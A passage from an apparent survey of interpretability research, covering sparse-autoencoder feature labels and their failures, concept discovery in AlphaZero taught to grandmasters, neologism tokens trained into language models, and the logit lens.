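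This is strong evidence for the label "Texas". Many changes to a model's activations would stop it from saying "Austin", but very few would make it name the capital of whichever place the researchers inserted. A label such as "Dallas and its surroundings" would also predict when the features fire, but would not explain this result.

The evidence for the rest of the graph is weaker. A substitute model can reach the same answer by a different route, and the interventions tested groups of features, not every arrow between them. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph cannot show why the model attended to "Dallas". Any computation the features miss goes into the error terms, which have no labels. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples show what the method can do when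 it works.

### Features for letters that aren't quite letters

Most concepts are vague, so it is hard to say exactly how wrong a label is. First letters are an exception, because anyone can check whether a token starts with *b*. Zhang and colleagues used first letters to test 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 168,964 tokens made of English letters.

For each letter, they looked in each SAE for the most specific feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. They counted it as a match if at least 70% of the tokens it fired on started with the letter. Only 5% of the 936 pairs of SAE and letter (36 SAEs and 26 letters) had a match. Choosing the feature with the best F1 score instead also gave 5%. The model itself does represent first letters, since a simple classifier trained on its activations identified them with 96% accuracy.

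In 55% of the pairs, the feature covered nearly all of the letter's tokens and no other whole letter, but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. In many of the extra tokens, the letter came second. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest that these features roughly mean "the letter near the start". This description is imprecise, because in their examples the feature for *b* also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", where the *b* comes fourth or fifth but starts a new word.

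An automatic label could easily hide this mismatch. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to write a short rule for each feature, then scored the rules on tokens the model had not seen. A rule for the *b* feature had an F1 score of 0.93 on these tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

The difference comes from the proportions in the sample. Suppose a feature fires on 5,000 of 168,000 tokens, and a rule matches 90% of those and 5% of the others. In a sample of 100 tokens of each kind, the rule would match 90 correct tokens and 5 wrong ones, for an F1 of 0.92. In the whole vocabulary, it matches 4,500 correct tokens and 8,150 wrong ones, and F1 falls to 0.51. Most tokens that match the rule don't activate the feature, but the balanced sample contains too few of these wrong matches to reveal the problem.

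The detection and fuzzing scores above also come from balanced samples. The problem may be worse for them, since most SAE features fire on less than 0.1% of text. A label that seems right three quarters of the time on a balanced sample could be wrong about most of the passages it picks out in a real collection.

Zhang and colleagues also tried features chosen at random instead of by letter. The language model found a rule for 79% of them, but only 26% had a rule that passed a fairly lenient held-out test. Some of the failures may be due to the use of single tokens, which are unlikely to reveal a feature that depends on the meaning of a whole paragraph.

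### When one feature takes over from another

The "French" feature in the example at the start of this section did not fire on French recipes because a more specific feature had taken its place. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this "feature absorption" and reports it in real SAEs. For instance, a feature may seem to stand for words that start with *s* but fail to fire on some of them because another feature already carries that information. The sparsity term encourages this because it penalizes one active feature less than two. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active features.

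In one Top-K SAE that Zhang and colleagues describe, the main feature for *s* missed 682 of the test tokens that start with *s*. In 486 of these cases, another feature carried the information about the first letter, and a single feature accounted for 306 of them. That feature responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, so it fires on both "stasis" and "estanding". Only 56% of the tokens it fires on start with *s*.

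Across all the SAEs, Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 features that absorbed part of a letter, and none lay entirely within the letter's main feature. About half of the tokens these features activated on didn't start with the letter. Absorption is usually described as involving a narrow concept, such as "starts with *st*", that lies entirely within a broader one. Here the model's concepts only partly overlapped, and the SAE used the more specific one where both applied.

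When an SAE has more active features, absorption falls, so features are less likely to miss part of a concept, but they are more likely to cover several concepts. In Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features, the absorption rate was between 22% and 32% when 20 to 40 features could be active at once, and at most 2.4% with 160 or more. But with 640 active features, the main feature for a typical letter also fired on at least half the tokens of about eight other letters.

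Absorption is a particular problem for auditors because a text may be in French even when the feature labelled "French" doesn't fire. Auditors who look only at the texts that activate the feature will not see these cases.

### Dictionaries that change with size

Researchers choose the number of features in an SAE, and that number affects which concepts they find. A feature in a small SAE may split into several in a larger one. If there were one true list of a model's concepts, researchers might expect a large enough SAE to find it, with each concept as a separate feature that doesn't split any further.

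Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this idea in two ways. They first moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace features that the smaller SAE already had. Others improved its reconstruction of the activations, so they must have carried information it lacked, which means that small dictionaries are incomplete.

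They then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. Many of the original features broke down into combinations of a few simpler features from a smaller SAE, which should not be possible if the original features were basic units. The "French recipe" feature in the earlier example breaks down in the same way, since its direction is 0.6 times the French direction plus 0.8 times the recipe direction.

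A larger dictionary can add concepts that a smaller one misses while replacing simple concepts with combinations. An auditor who finds no feature for a concept may have used a dictionary of the wrong size. Leask and colleagues suggest that researchers either look for a better way to find basic units or choose a dictionary size that suits their task.

### Good labels for a model that has learned nothing

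A label can accurately describe a feature that gives us little information about what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then replaced the models' weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything the models had learned, and trained new SAEs on the randomized models. The random SAE in the earlier table was instead an untrained SAE applied to a normal model.

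For the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in smaller models the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. As a check, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's usual vector in a trained model with fresh random numbers every time the word appeared. The labels for this version scored close to chance, which shows that the test could detect meaningless features.

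The explanation is probably that a random network still carries information about its input. If the word "Tuesday" always enters the network as the same vector, it will tend to produce similar activations, and an SAE can learn a feature for it. The label "the word Tuesday" would be correct and score very well. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random models mostly fired on one or a few different tokens, and that this didn't change in later layers. In the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as you would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts.

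So a high average score can come from simple features that reflect the text more than the model, though this doesn't mean that SAE features of trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers always compare their results with a random model and measure how abstract the features are. An intervention test like the one on Texas is harder to pass with such features, because a random model has no learned information about capitals to redirect.

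### What SAEs may still be good for

Some researchers accept many of these criticisms but think they apply mainly to one kind of use. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes between acting on known concepts, such as by detecting them or steering a model towards them, and discovering unknown ones. It accepts that SAEs may do worse than simpler methods at the first kind of task, but argues that they are powerful tools for the second. Its examples include finding unexpected concepts that bias a model's output or predict a patient's health.

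The letter experiments support the first half of this argument. A classifier trained on labelled examples can identify whether a token starts with *b* with 96% accuracy, while hardly any SAE has a feature that matches the letter. But to train the classifier, the researcher had to think of first letters and have the labels, and an SAE can be trained without either.

There is also some evidence for the second half. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs in which at least 70% of the tokens that activated one feature also activated another, broader one. When the broader feature was fairly specific, 70% of the pairs they tested had a sensible relationship, such as the features for Reuters and CNN under one for news media. Nobody had given the SAE these categories. However, most features had no fairly specific broader feature above them, and the relationship was rarely meaningful when the broader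 feature fired on more than 10% of tokens.

They also found concepts that no single feature showed. One feature activated on forms of the word "add" and another on verbs for arranging and sorting. The tokens that activated both were verbs such as "add", "insert" and "delete", and a rule for this group had an F1 score of 0.94. Rules worked well for 31% of the 120 overlaps tested, so an auditor who reads only the labels of individual features could miss some of the concepts an SAE has learned.

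A feature that misses some cases is less of a problem for discovery than for detection. If a feature fires on only some French texts, it can still alert an auditor that the model treats French differently, and the auditor can then train a classifier or run an intervention to check. But the auditor has to notice the feature first, and with a million features, that usually means searching their labels. If a language model had labelled the feature "formal writing", a search for languages would not find it.

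## AlphaZero's chess concepts, taught to grandmasters

An auditor can miss a feature because its label is wrong, and some concepts may have no suitable label at all. Chess is a good place to look for such concepts because programs play it far better than people, and players have had centuries to name its ideas. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere searched for unnamed concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They then tried to teach some of these concepts to grandmasters without describing them in words.

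AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses the network to explore many lines, or sequences of moves by both players, and chooses the most promising one.

### Concepts that players already have

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) began by using probes to look for familiar concepts. A probe is a simple formula trained to predict a chosen concept from a network's activations, without changing the network. The classifier in the previous section that identified the first letters of tokens was a probe.

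For a concept with a numerical value, such as one player's lead in pawns, the probe computes w · z + b, where z is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, such as whether a player still has both bishops, a function then turns this number into a probability. McGrath and colleagues trained their probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish, a chess program whose developers had written formulas for ideas such as king safety. McGrath and colleagues programmed another 116 themselves.

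Researchers trained separate probes for each layer and for different stages of AlphaZero's training. The probes predicted many concepts poorly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that point in training, accuracy rose layer by layer through roughly the first half of the network and then levelled off. Probes did poorly on the raw board and on an untrained network, so AlphaZero must have learned to compute much of what the probes found in the trained network.

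McGrath and colleagues also used the human concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win. Material, the total value of a player's pieces, began to matter after 2,000 training steps, but king safety and mobility mattered little before 32,000. After 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those beginners learn, such as a queen being worth nine pawns.

Before he knew the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, studied games between earlier and later versions of AlphaZero and saw a similar order. In his view, the version from 16,000 training steps had a crude understanding of material and the version from 32,000 steps a solid one. The later version won all 100 of their games.

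A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but not that the network uses that information to choose moves. Probes also find only the concepts that a researcher has thought of. When McGrath and colleagues tried a method that needs no list of concepts, they could not explain most of the patterns it found in the later layers. AlphaZero's activations also became less similar to Stockfish's measure of threats late in training, as AlphaZero grew stronger. The later layers may therefore contain concepts that players don't have.

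### Comparing better and worse lines

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) developed a way to look for such concepts. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task, and assume that AlphaZero represents it as a direction in activation space. To find these directions, they compare the line AlphaZero's search chooses with a line it rejects. If the chosen line is clearly better, that may be because it contains more of some concept, such as active pieces.

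Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after *t* moves of the worse one. The concept vector v is the solution to this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping it small pushes most of these numbers to zero, which should remove irrelevant information. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that is merely better than its neighbours.

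A vector of zeros would satisfy the conditions as written, so a working version has to require a minimum difference, such as 1. Suppose a layer has three numbers, and the chosen line's activations minus the worse line's are (1, 0.5, 0) after one move and (2, −1, 0.5) after two. The vector (0, 2, 0) gives differences of 1 and −2, so it fails on the second move. The vector (1, 0, 0) gives 1 and 2, and no vector with a smaller sum of absolute values meets both conditions.

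The layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 numbers each, and a pair of lines gives far fewer conditions. Many vectors could therefore satisfy them, and the one with the smallest total may reflect a quirk of a single position. Schut and colleagues reduced this risk by adding additional worse lines that branch off from the chosen line at later moves. They also ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally. When the better line might work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

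The researchers chose starting positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, so it would be expected to score about 61% against the other. Since both were already very strong, their disagreements should involve things AlphaZero learned late in training.

### Teaching the concepts to another network

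Schut and colleagues then checked whether each concept was useful by trying to teach it to an earlier version of AlphaZero:

1. They collected other positions in which the concept vector separates the chosen line from a worse one. They call these positions prototypes.
2. As the student, they took the latest earlier version that agreed with the final network's preferred move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
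3. They trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
4. They measured how often the two networks preferred the same move on the remaining prototypes.

A weak player can learn from almost any of a strong player's moves, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they present, students trained on prototypes improved more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the concept as AlphaZero normally did after 10,000 to 250,000 training steps.

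However, students who trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so part of their advantage may have come from prototypes being better lessons in general, rather than from the particular concept. The filter still removed 97.6% of the candidates.

### Comparing the concepts with human games

A useful concept may already be familiar to players. To look for new ones, Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent directions each set of activations covered. In one of the two layers they chose, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In the other, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544.

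They then rebuilt each concept vector from a limited number of directions, taken either from AlphaZero's games or from the human games, and measured the error. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error for every number of directions they tried.

For example, suppose the concept vector is (3, 4) and each set of games supplies one direction, (1, 0) for the human games and (0, 1) for AlphaZero's. The closest match from the human games is (3, 0), which misses by 4, while the closest from AlphaZero's games is (0, 4), which misses by 3. The concept would pass at this size, although the match from the human games is almost as close.

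This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates. Passing it doesn't prove that a concept is unknown to people, because grandmasters may know an idea they rarely get to use. Schut and colleagues preferred a numerical measure because any description in words would resemble existing concepts, and they suggest that a truly new concept might need a new word.

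### The grandmaster study

Four grandmasters took part, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, in three phases:

1. They solved about four puzzles per concept by finding the best continuation.
2. They studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. They solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

Schut and colleagues used prototypes as the puzzles and divided them at random between the first and third phases. They gave the players no descriptions of the concepts and didn't tell them which puzzles belonged together. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's solution.

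| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +6 |

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before seeing AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards.

In one puzzle from the first phase, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, to g5. In AlphaZero's main line, Black attacks the bishop by advancing a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance has weakened the protection around Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would leave White losing.

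The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the third. In another puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "useful" but a later part of the plan "not natural". Players also described ideas as "clever" and "something new", and one called a position "very complicated—not easy to understand what to do".

### How strong the evidence is

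Schut and colleagues report an average improvement of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the improvement statistically significant. That standard error seems too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. If the changes were whole numbers of puzzles, this split and average would give a standard error of at least 0.32. The improvement could still be significant, but a sign test, which ignores the size of each change, gives p = 0.11.

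The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The new puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have benefited from practice. They may also have learned to look for strange moves after seeing several in AlphaZero's lines. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that top players already search for moves that aren't obvious. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions before taking the same final test. Schut and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the networks but not for the grandmasters.

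The comparison matters because people can learn from a strong program's moves without concept vectors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research by Shin and colleagues, who found that human Go players improved after superhuman programs arrived, partly by moving away from traditional strategies. The grandmasters might likewise have improved by studying any good selection of AlphaZero's moves. Schut and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept and call for a larger study.

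### Learning a concept without a name

Even if AlphaZero's lines caused the improvement, the players may not have learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues asked them to summarise their thinking in each phase, but the reported scores count only solutions that matched AlphaZero's. A player could find a move by luck, or understand why each move is good without noticing what the puzzles have in common.

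To find out, researchers could give players new positions, including some that look similar but don't involve the concept, and ask which ones belong with the earlier puzzles. This would be a prediction test of the player's understanding rather than of a label.

It is also hard to say what the players should have learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the bishop puzzle as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and defensive aims, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. This description would fit many good plans. They warn that it may miss much of the concept and accept that the link between the concept's puzzles may not be clear.

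To learn more, they built a graph of how the concept relates to concepts that already have names. The graph linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which fits the puzzles. But a player can't learn from these links how to recognise the concept in a new position.

If the improvement is real, this case shows that a concept can pass the use test without a label. In the experiment on Michie's ultra-strong criterion, students had Metagol's written rules, while the grandmasters had only examples. Teaching by example avoids the risk of a misleading name, but it would make an audit harder to share, because someone who had learned to recognise an unnamed concept would need to teach it to colleagues with the same kind of examples before they could check the finding.

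### Later work in chess

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, also compare better and worse moves, but describe the difference in words. Their method, BinProp, uses a language model to find properties that appear after one move but not after the other. They score an explanation by how well the motifs it describes generalise to new positions, which is close to a prediction test. Explanations from directly prompting leading language models often relied on superficial features of the board. BinProp nearly tripled the average score.

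This makes explanations easier to check and share than a set of puzzles. However, BinProp can only use properties that the language model can put into words, so it may miss the kind of concept that Schut and colleagues were looking for.

It is also unclear how far AlphaZero's concepts extend beyond standard chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues analysed only standard positions. The paper studies a different network, rated 2750 in standard chess, that plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. That network seems to depend heavily on familiar kinds of position, and some of AlphaZero's concepts might too.

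### From chess to science

The best-documented scientific example comes from Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. It examined Pleiades, made by Prima Mente, to find out how the model detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. The analysis suggested that fragment length was an important signal. According to the trade publication GEN, fragmentation patterns reflect biological processes such as how cells die and package their DNA.

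Goodfire then trained a much simpler model using only fragment lengths. Its AUROC was 0.78, which means it would score a randomly chosen person with Alzheimer's higher than a randomly chosen person without it about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The simple model is a useful check because testing it doesn't rely on Pleiades or on anyone's description of Pleiades' features.

But scientists could already name and measure fragment length, whereas AlphaZero's concepts may be new. The connection between fragment length and Alzheimer's may be a discovery, though the evidence so far comes from a pilot study reported by the company that did the work. The simple model also shows only that fragment length carries information about the disease. Showing how much Pleiades relies on fragment length would require an intervention on Pleiades itself.

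*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tries to make this kind of search more systematic. It trains SAEs on the activations of medical models, interprets the features as coded clinical concepts and assesses whether they could lead to discoveries. Codes make features easier to compare with medical records. But if the codes come from an existing list, a feature that represents something new may get the nearest familiar code, much as *Network Dissection* could only give a neuron a label from Broden.

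It is also hard to measure how well such methods find new concepts, because nobody has a list of the concepts they should find. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore tests whether its method can rediscover known concepts. Success makes the method more credible, but a new feature could still be an accident of the data or the model.

*From Observation to Insight* (2026) makes a related objection, that this research interprets "the *model*, not the *world*". It cites a study in which the attention patterns of models trained on data from single cells reflected which genes tend to be active together, rather than which genes control others. Someone could describe such a pattern perfectly and still be wrong about the biology. A chess player can test an unfamiliar idea by playing out the position, but a biologist may need months of experiments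 to find out whether one gene controls another.

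## New words for a language model's concepts

The AlphaZero study left its chess concepts without names. Kim, who worked on that study, later took up the naming problem for AI in general. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for such concepts. Their argument has three steps:

1. Models and people divide up the world differently, so each has concepts that the other lacks.
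2. Existing words therefore misdescribe a model's concepts.
3. People and models need new, shared words for them.

For the first step, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim rely mainly on examples from games. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. The researchers suggest that AlphaGo chose the move using a concept unknown to people. But a program can also find a surprising move by searching further with familiar concepts. Language models learn from human writing, so they may share more of our concepts than a program that learns only from games.

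Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim disagree with people who expect the remaining differences to disappear as models grow. They argue that meaningless changes to a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically, and that superhuman systems will widen the gap. But superhuman ability is weak evidence for a wider gap, because a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic without having any new concepts.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim illustrate the second step with a neuron that OpenAI found in 2017 and named the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether a text was positive or negative. They would write its concept as sentiment with a small M, for "machine", as a reminder that it may differ from the human concept. This is a milder version of McDermott's advice to use names like G0034, but the English word can still mislead people. A longer description can also correct a bad label, as "the letter near the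 start" did for some SAE features. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, so their paper's title is stronger than their argument supports.

The third step is then mostly about convenience. People could describe a house every time they mentioned one, but the word "house" is shorter and they can build on it, as in "houseboat". This is a good reason to want new words, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is different from understanding it. People can understand the predicate inv1, which is also a new word, because its rules define it, but a new word for a language model's concept has no such rules.

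### Training a word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed a way to add such words to a language model. Their method trains only one new embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a token:

1. Add a token, such as ~flattery, to the vocabulary and start it with the embedding of an unrelated word.
2. Take ordinary questions and add "Give me a ~flattery answer" to each.
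3. Pair each question with an answer that shows the behaviour and one that is typical of the model.
4. Adjust the new embedding until the model favours the first answer, and leave all its other numbers frozen.

Let C be how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, and R the same for the rejected one. The loss, a version of a method called APO-up, is:

loss = −ln σ(β(C − R)) − ln σ(βC)

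The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to changes. At the start, C and R are both 0, so the loss is 1.39. With β = 0.2, raising C to 10 and lowering R to −5 reduces it to 0.18. If both answers become less likely, with C at −5 and R at −20, the loss is still 1.36. The second term is meant to stop the model from succeeding merely by making the rejected answer even less likely than the chosen one.

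Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained words for seven simple behaviours in the small model Gemma 3 4B, using 2,100 examples for each word. They measured how far each word moved the model's answers from its usual ones towards the training examples. A score of 100% means the answers matched the examples on that measure, and a higher score means they went further. The last two columns come from Gemma's own descriptions of the new words.

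| Behaviour | Usual answers | Training examples | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 778 words | 1,512 words | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 787 words | 90 words | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 42.9 sentences | 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Using "like" | 0.3% of words | 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 1.6 out of 10 | 8.5 out of 10 | 103% | 100% | 33% |
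| Refusal | 1.3 out of 10 | 9.1 out of 10 | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 1.3 out of 10 | 7.6 out of 10 | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The new words worked very well except for long answers. Of the words for five more specific concepts, such as references to islands, four did about as well as a written description of the concept.

*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and plain English instructions closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word closed 69.2% and plain English instructions closed 85.7%. When a prompt used both new words, the score for child-friendliness fell to 23.4%.

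A new word therefore isn't much use when an English instruction already works, and researchers had used English instructions to produce all these training examples. The method would be more valuable for concepts that come from a model. In an early experiment, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had an older Gemma model score its own answers, then trained a word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gave most answers a 4. Still, the negated word led Gemma to refuse to give a recipe for tiramisu, and refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest.

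Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also trained a word for answers to which Gemini, a stronger Google model, would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. The word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when they put five examples in the prompt instead. This word is closer to a machine concept, since few people could pick out those answers by reading them. But the paper reports descriptions only for the seven simple behaviours, where people already knew what each word should mean.

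### Asking the model what a word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call a model's description of a new word a self-verbalisation. They obtained these descriptions by asking Gemma for synonyms and by giving it twelve prompts asking, for example, what ~wrong responses are like. Gemini then condensed the twelve replies into one instruction.

These descriptions may be false, so the researchers checked them with a plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured whether the model behaved the same way. This is like a reconstruction test, but it tries to recreate the model's behaviour rather than its internal state.

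The long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the words themselves. However, a misleading description can still score highly. The examples for ~wrong came from a request for incorrect answers. The description was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, avoid complete sentences and make spelling mistakes. It scored 127%, probably because nonsense answers also count as incorrect. A stricter evaluation would check whether the two sets of answers are similar in other ways, such as length and grammar.

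The descriptions also don't come entirely from Gemma's own account of the word. Many of its replies about ~like were full of "like", and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues suspect that Gemini's summary reflects this. An auditor might still find the summary useful, but it would be Gemini's observation of Gemma's behaviour.

Single synonyms did much worse, with an average of 39% even for the best one. Some synonyms seem to reflect the word the embedding started from. The embedding for ~like started as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". The one for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. Park and colleagues got more sensible results when they started from "general". Their word for short answers had synonyms such as "brief" and "succinct", and the one for children's answers had "childlike" and "simple".

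Mistral's output also included made-up words for child-friendly answers, such as "Poornessily", defined as making things easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues had allowed the model to generate the new token, which Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had not. Park and colleagues suspect that the made-up words were failed attempts to generate it.

### A synonym that works on models

Researchers trained a word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma's reply falsely described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" among the synonyms. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post that summarises the project, the team first took this as a negative result. They found that "lack" was useful only when they tried it.

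When they then added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. After a brief introduction, its recipe for tiramisu read "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat". The instruction also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they seem unrelated to a human reader but affect models similarly. Another example is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering and closed 25% of the gap.

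The effect of "lack" is large, but it is less clear that only machines understand the word this way. A person asked for "a lack answer" might also take it as a request to leave something out. The odd wording itself could also have contributed, although "Give me a record answer" is just as odd and made almost no difference. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so testing models from other companies would show how widely the meaning is shared.

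"Lack" wasn't the most effective synonym either, closing 65% of the gap in sentence count while "statement" closed 86%. The blog post argues that "lack" matches the terse tone of the trained word better than an explicit request for a single sentence, but it bases this on examples rather than a measurement. The result matters to auditors mainly because it shows that an ordinary English word can affect a model in a way that its dictionary meaning doesn't suggest. The odd vocabulary in some models' reasoning causes a similar problem.

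### Whether a trained word names a concept

The main objection to this method is that a trained word may fit a behaviour without naming any concept the model already had. Training can set the thousands of numbers in the word's embedding to whatever values fit the behaviour. The resulting word might activate several separate concepts at once, such as brevity, bluntness and a lack of formatting.

Earlier work on soft prompts, which are sets of trained embeddings that replace written instructions, gives some support to this objection. Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues, in *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, found that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from natural language, so comparing them directly with words may be misleading. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues similarly noticed that training could make their new embeddings unusually large.

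Because the rest of the model is frozen, everything it does in response to the new word must come from abilities it already had. But a model that can give short, blunt, unformatted answers doesn't necessarily treat those qualities as one concept.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also reply that their words differ from soft prompts because people can use them in ordinary sentences. The evidence for this is mixed. When Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained words using only one sentence, the words closed 101% of the gap in that sentence, 75% across a range of wordings and 52% when a prompt contained two new words. Training with 16 different sentences, some of them negated, raised the last two scores to 96% and 76%. If training with one sentence had found the embedding of an existing concept, you would expect the word to work in other sentences from the start.

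Later studies have combined and negated trained words. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) trained tokens for specific skills separately and found that they could work together without further training, although the training was unstable. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained embeddings on written definitions instead of examples. With its token for hallucinations, or made-up claims, a model hallucinated more when the prompt asked for hallucinations and less when the prompt negated the token. These tokens behave somewhat like words, but a method that starts from a definition cannot find a concept that nobody has defined.

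Africa and Holmes (2026) ran the most direct test in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. Their goal was to tie harmful behaviour to a token that users cannot type, which required the model to recognise what the token stood for. In a pilot, they showed two small Qwen models answers with and without a behaviour and asked about the new word. The words failed this test in 11 of 12 cases when the training used only requests like "Give me a ~flattery answer", but passed in 17 of 18 runs when the training instead used questions about the word, such as which of two answers showed more of it.

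The pilot didn't measure how well the failed words controlled behaviour. But if they worked as well as those in the earlier studies, a model can follow a new word as an instruction without being able to recognise examples of it.

A model may give a poor self-verbalisation of a word even when it has learned to recognise and use it. Africa and Holmes trained a word for reckless sports advice in three larger models, using questions about the word, and then asked each model 90 times for a one-word meaning or synonym. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", though it also gave "risky" and "careless" a few times. Gemma's most common answers were "understand", "lied" and "succeed". OLMo's were "entity" and "object", which are close to "thing", the word that the embedding had started from. According to the blog post, its authors don't know when self-verbalisation works.

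A description of a trained word may also need a check that doesn't depend on the model's own description. *Concept Tokens* proposes using SAEs to find which features a new token affects. If the word for flattery mainly activated one feature that also fired on flattery in ordinary text, that would be much better evidence that the word names a concept the model already had. If it activated dozens of unrelated features, the word would be closer to a soft prompt.

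## Reading activations as words the model is ready to say

Neologism learning adds a new word to a model, and researchers then have to find out what it means. They can also work in the other direction, starting with an activation and finding which of the model's existing words it makes more likely. Those words serve as labels for the activation, so nobody has to write any.

The simplest tool for this is the *logit lens*. A language model turns its final residual stream into a prediction in three steps. It rescales the numbers (norm), multiplies them by a fixed matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The logit lens applies these steps early, to the residual stream h at some middle layer ℓ:

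logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

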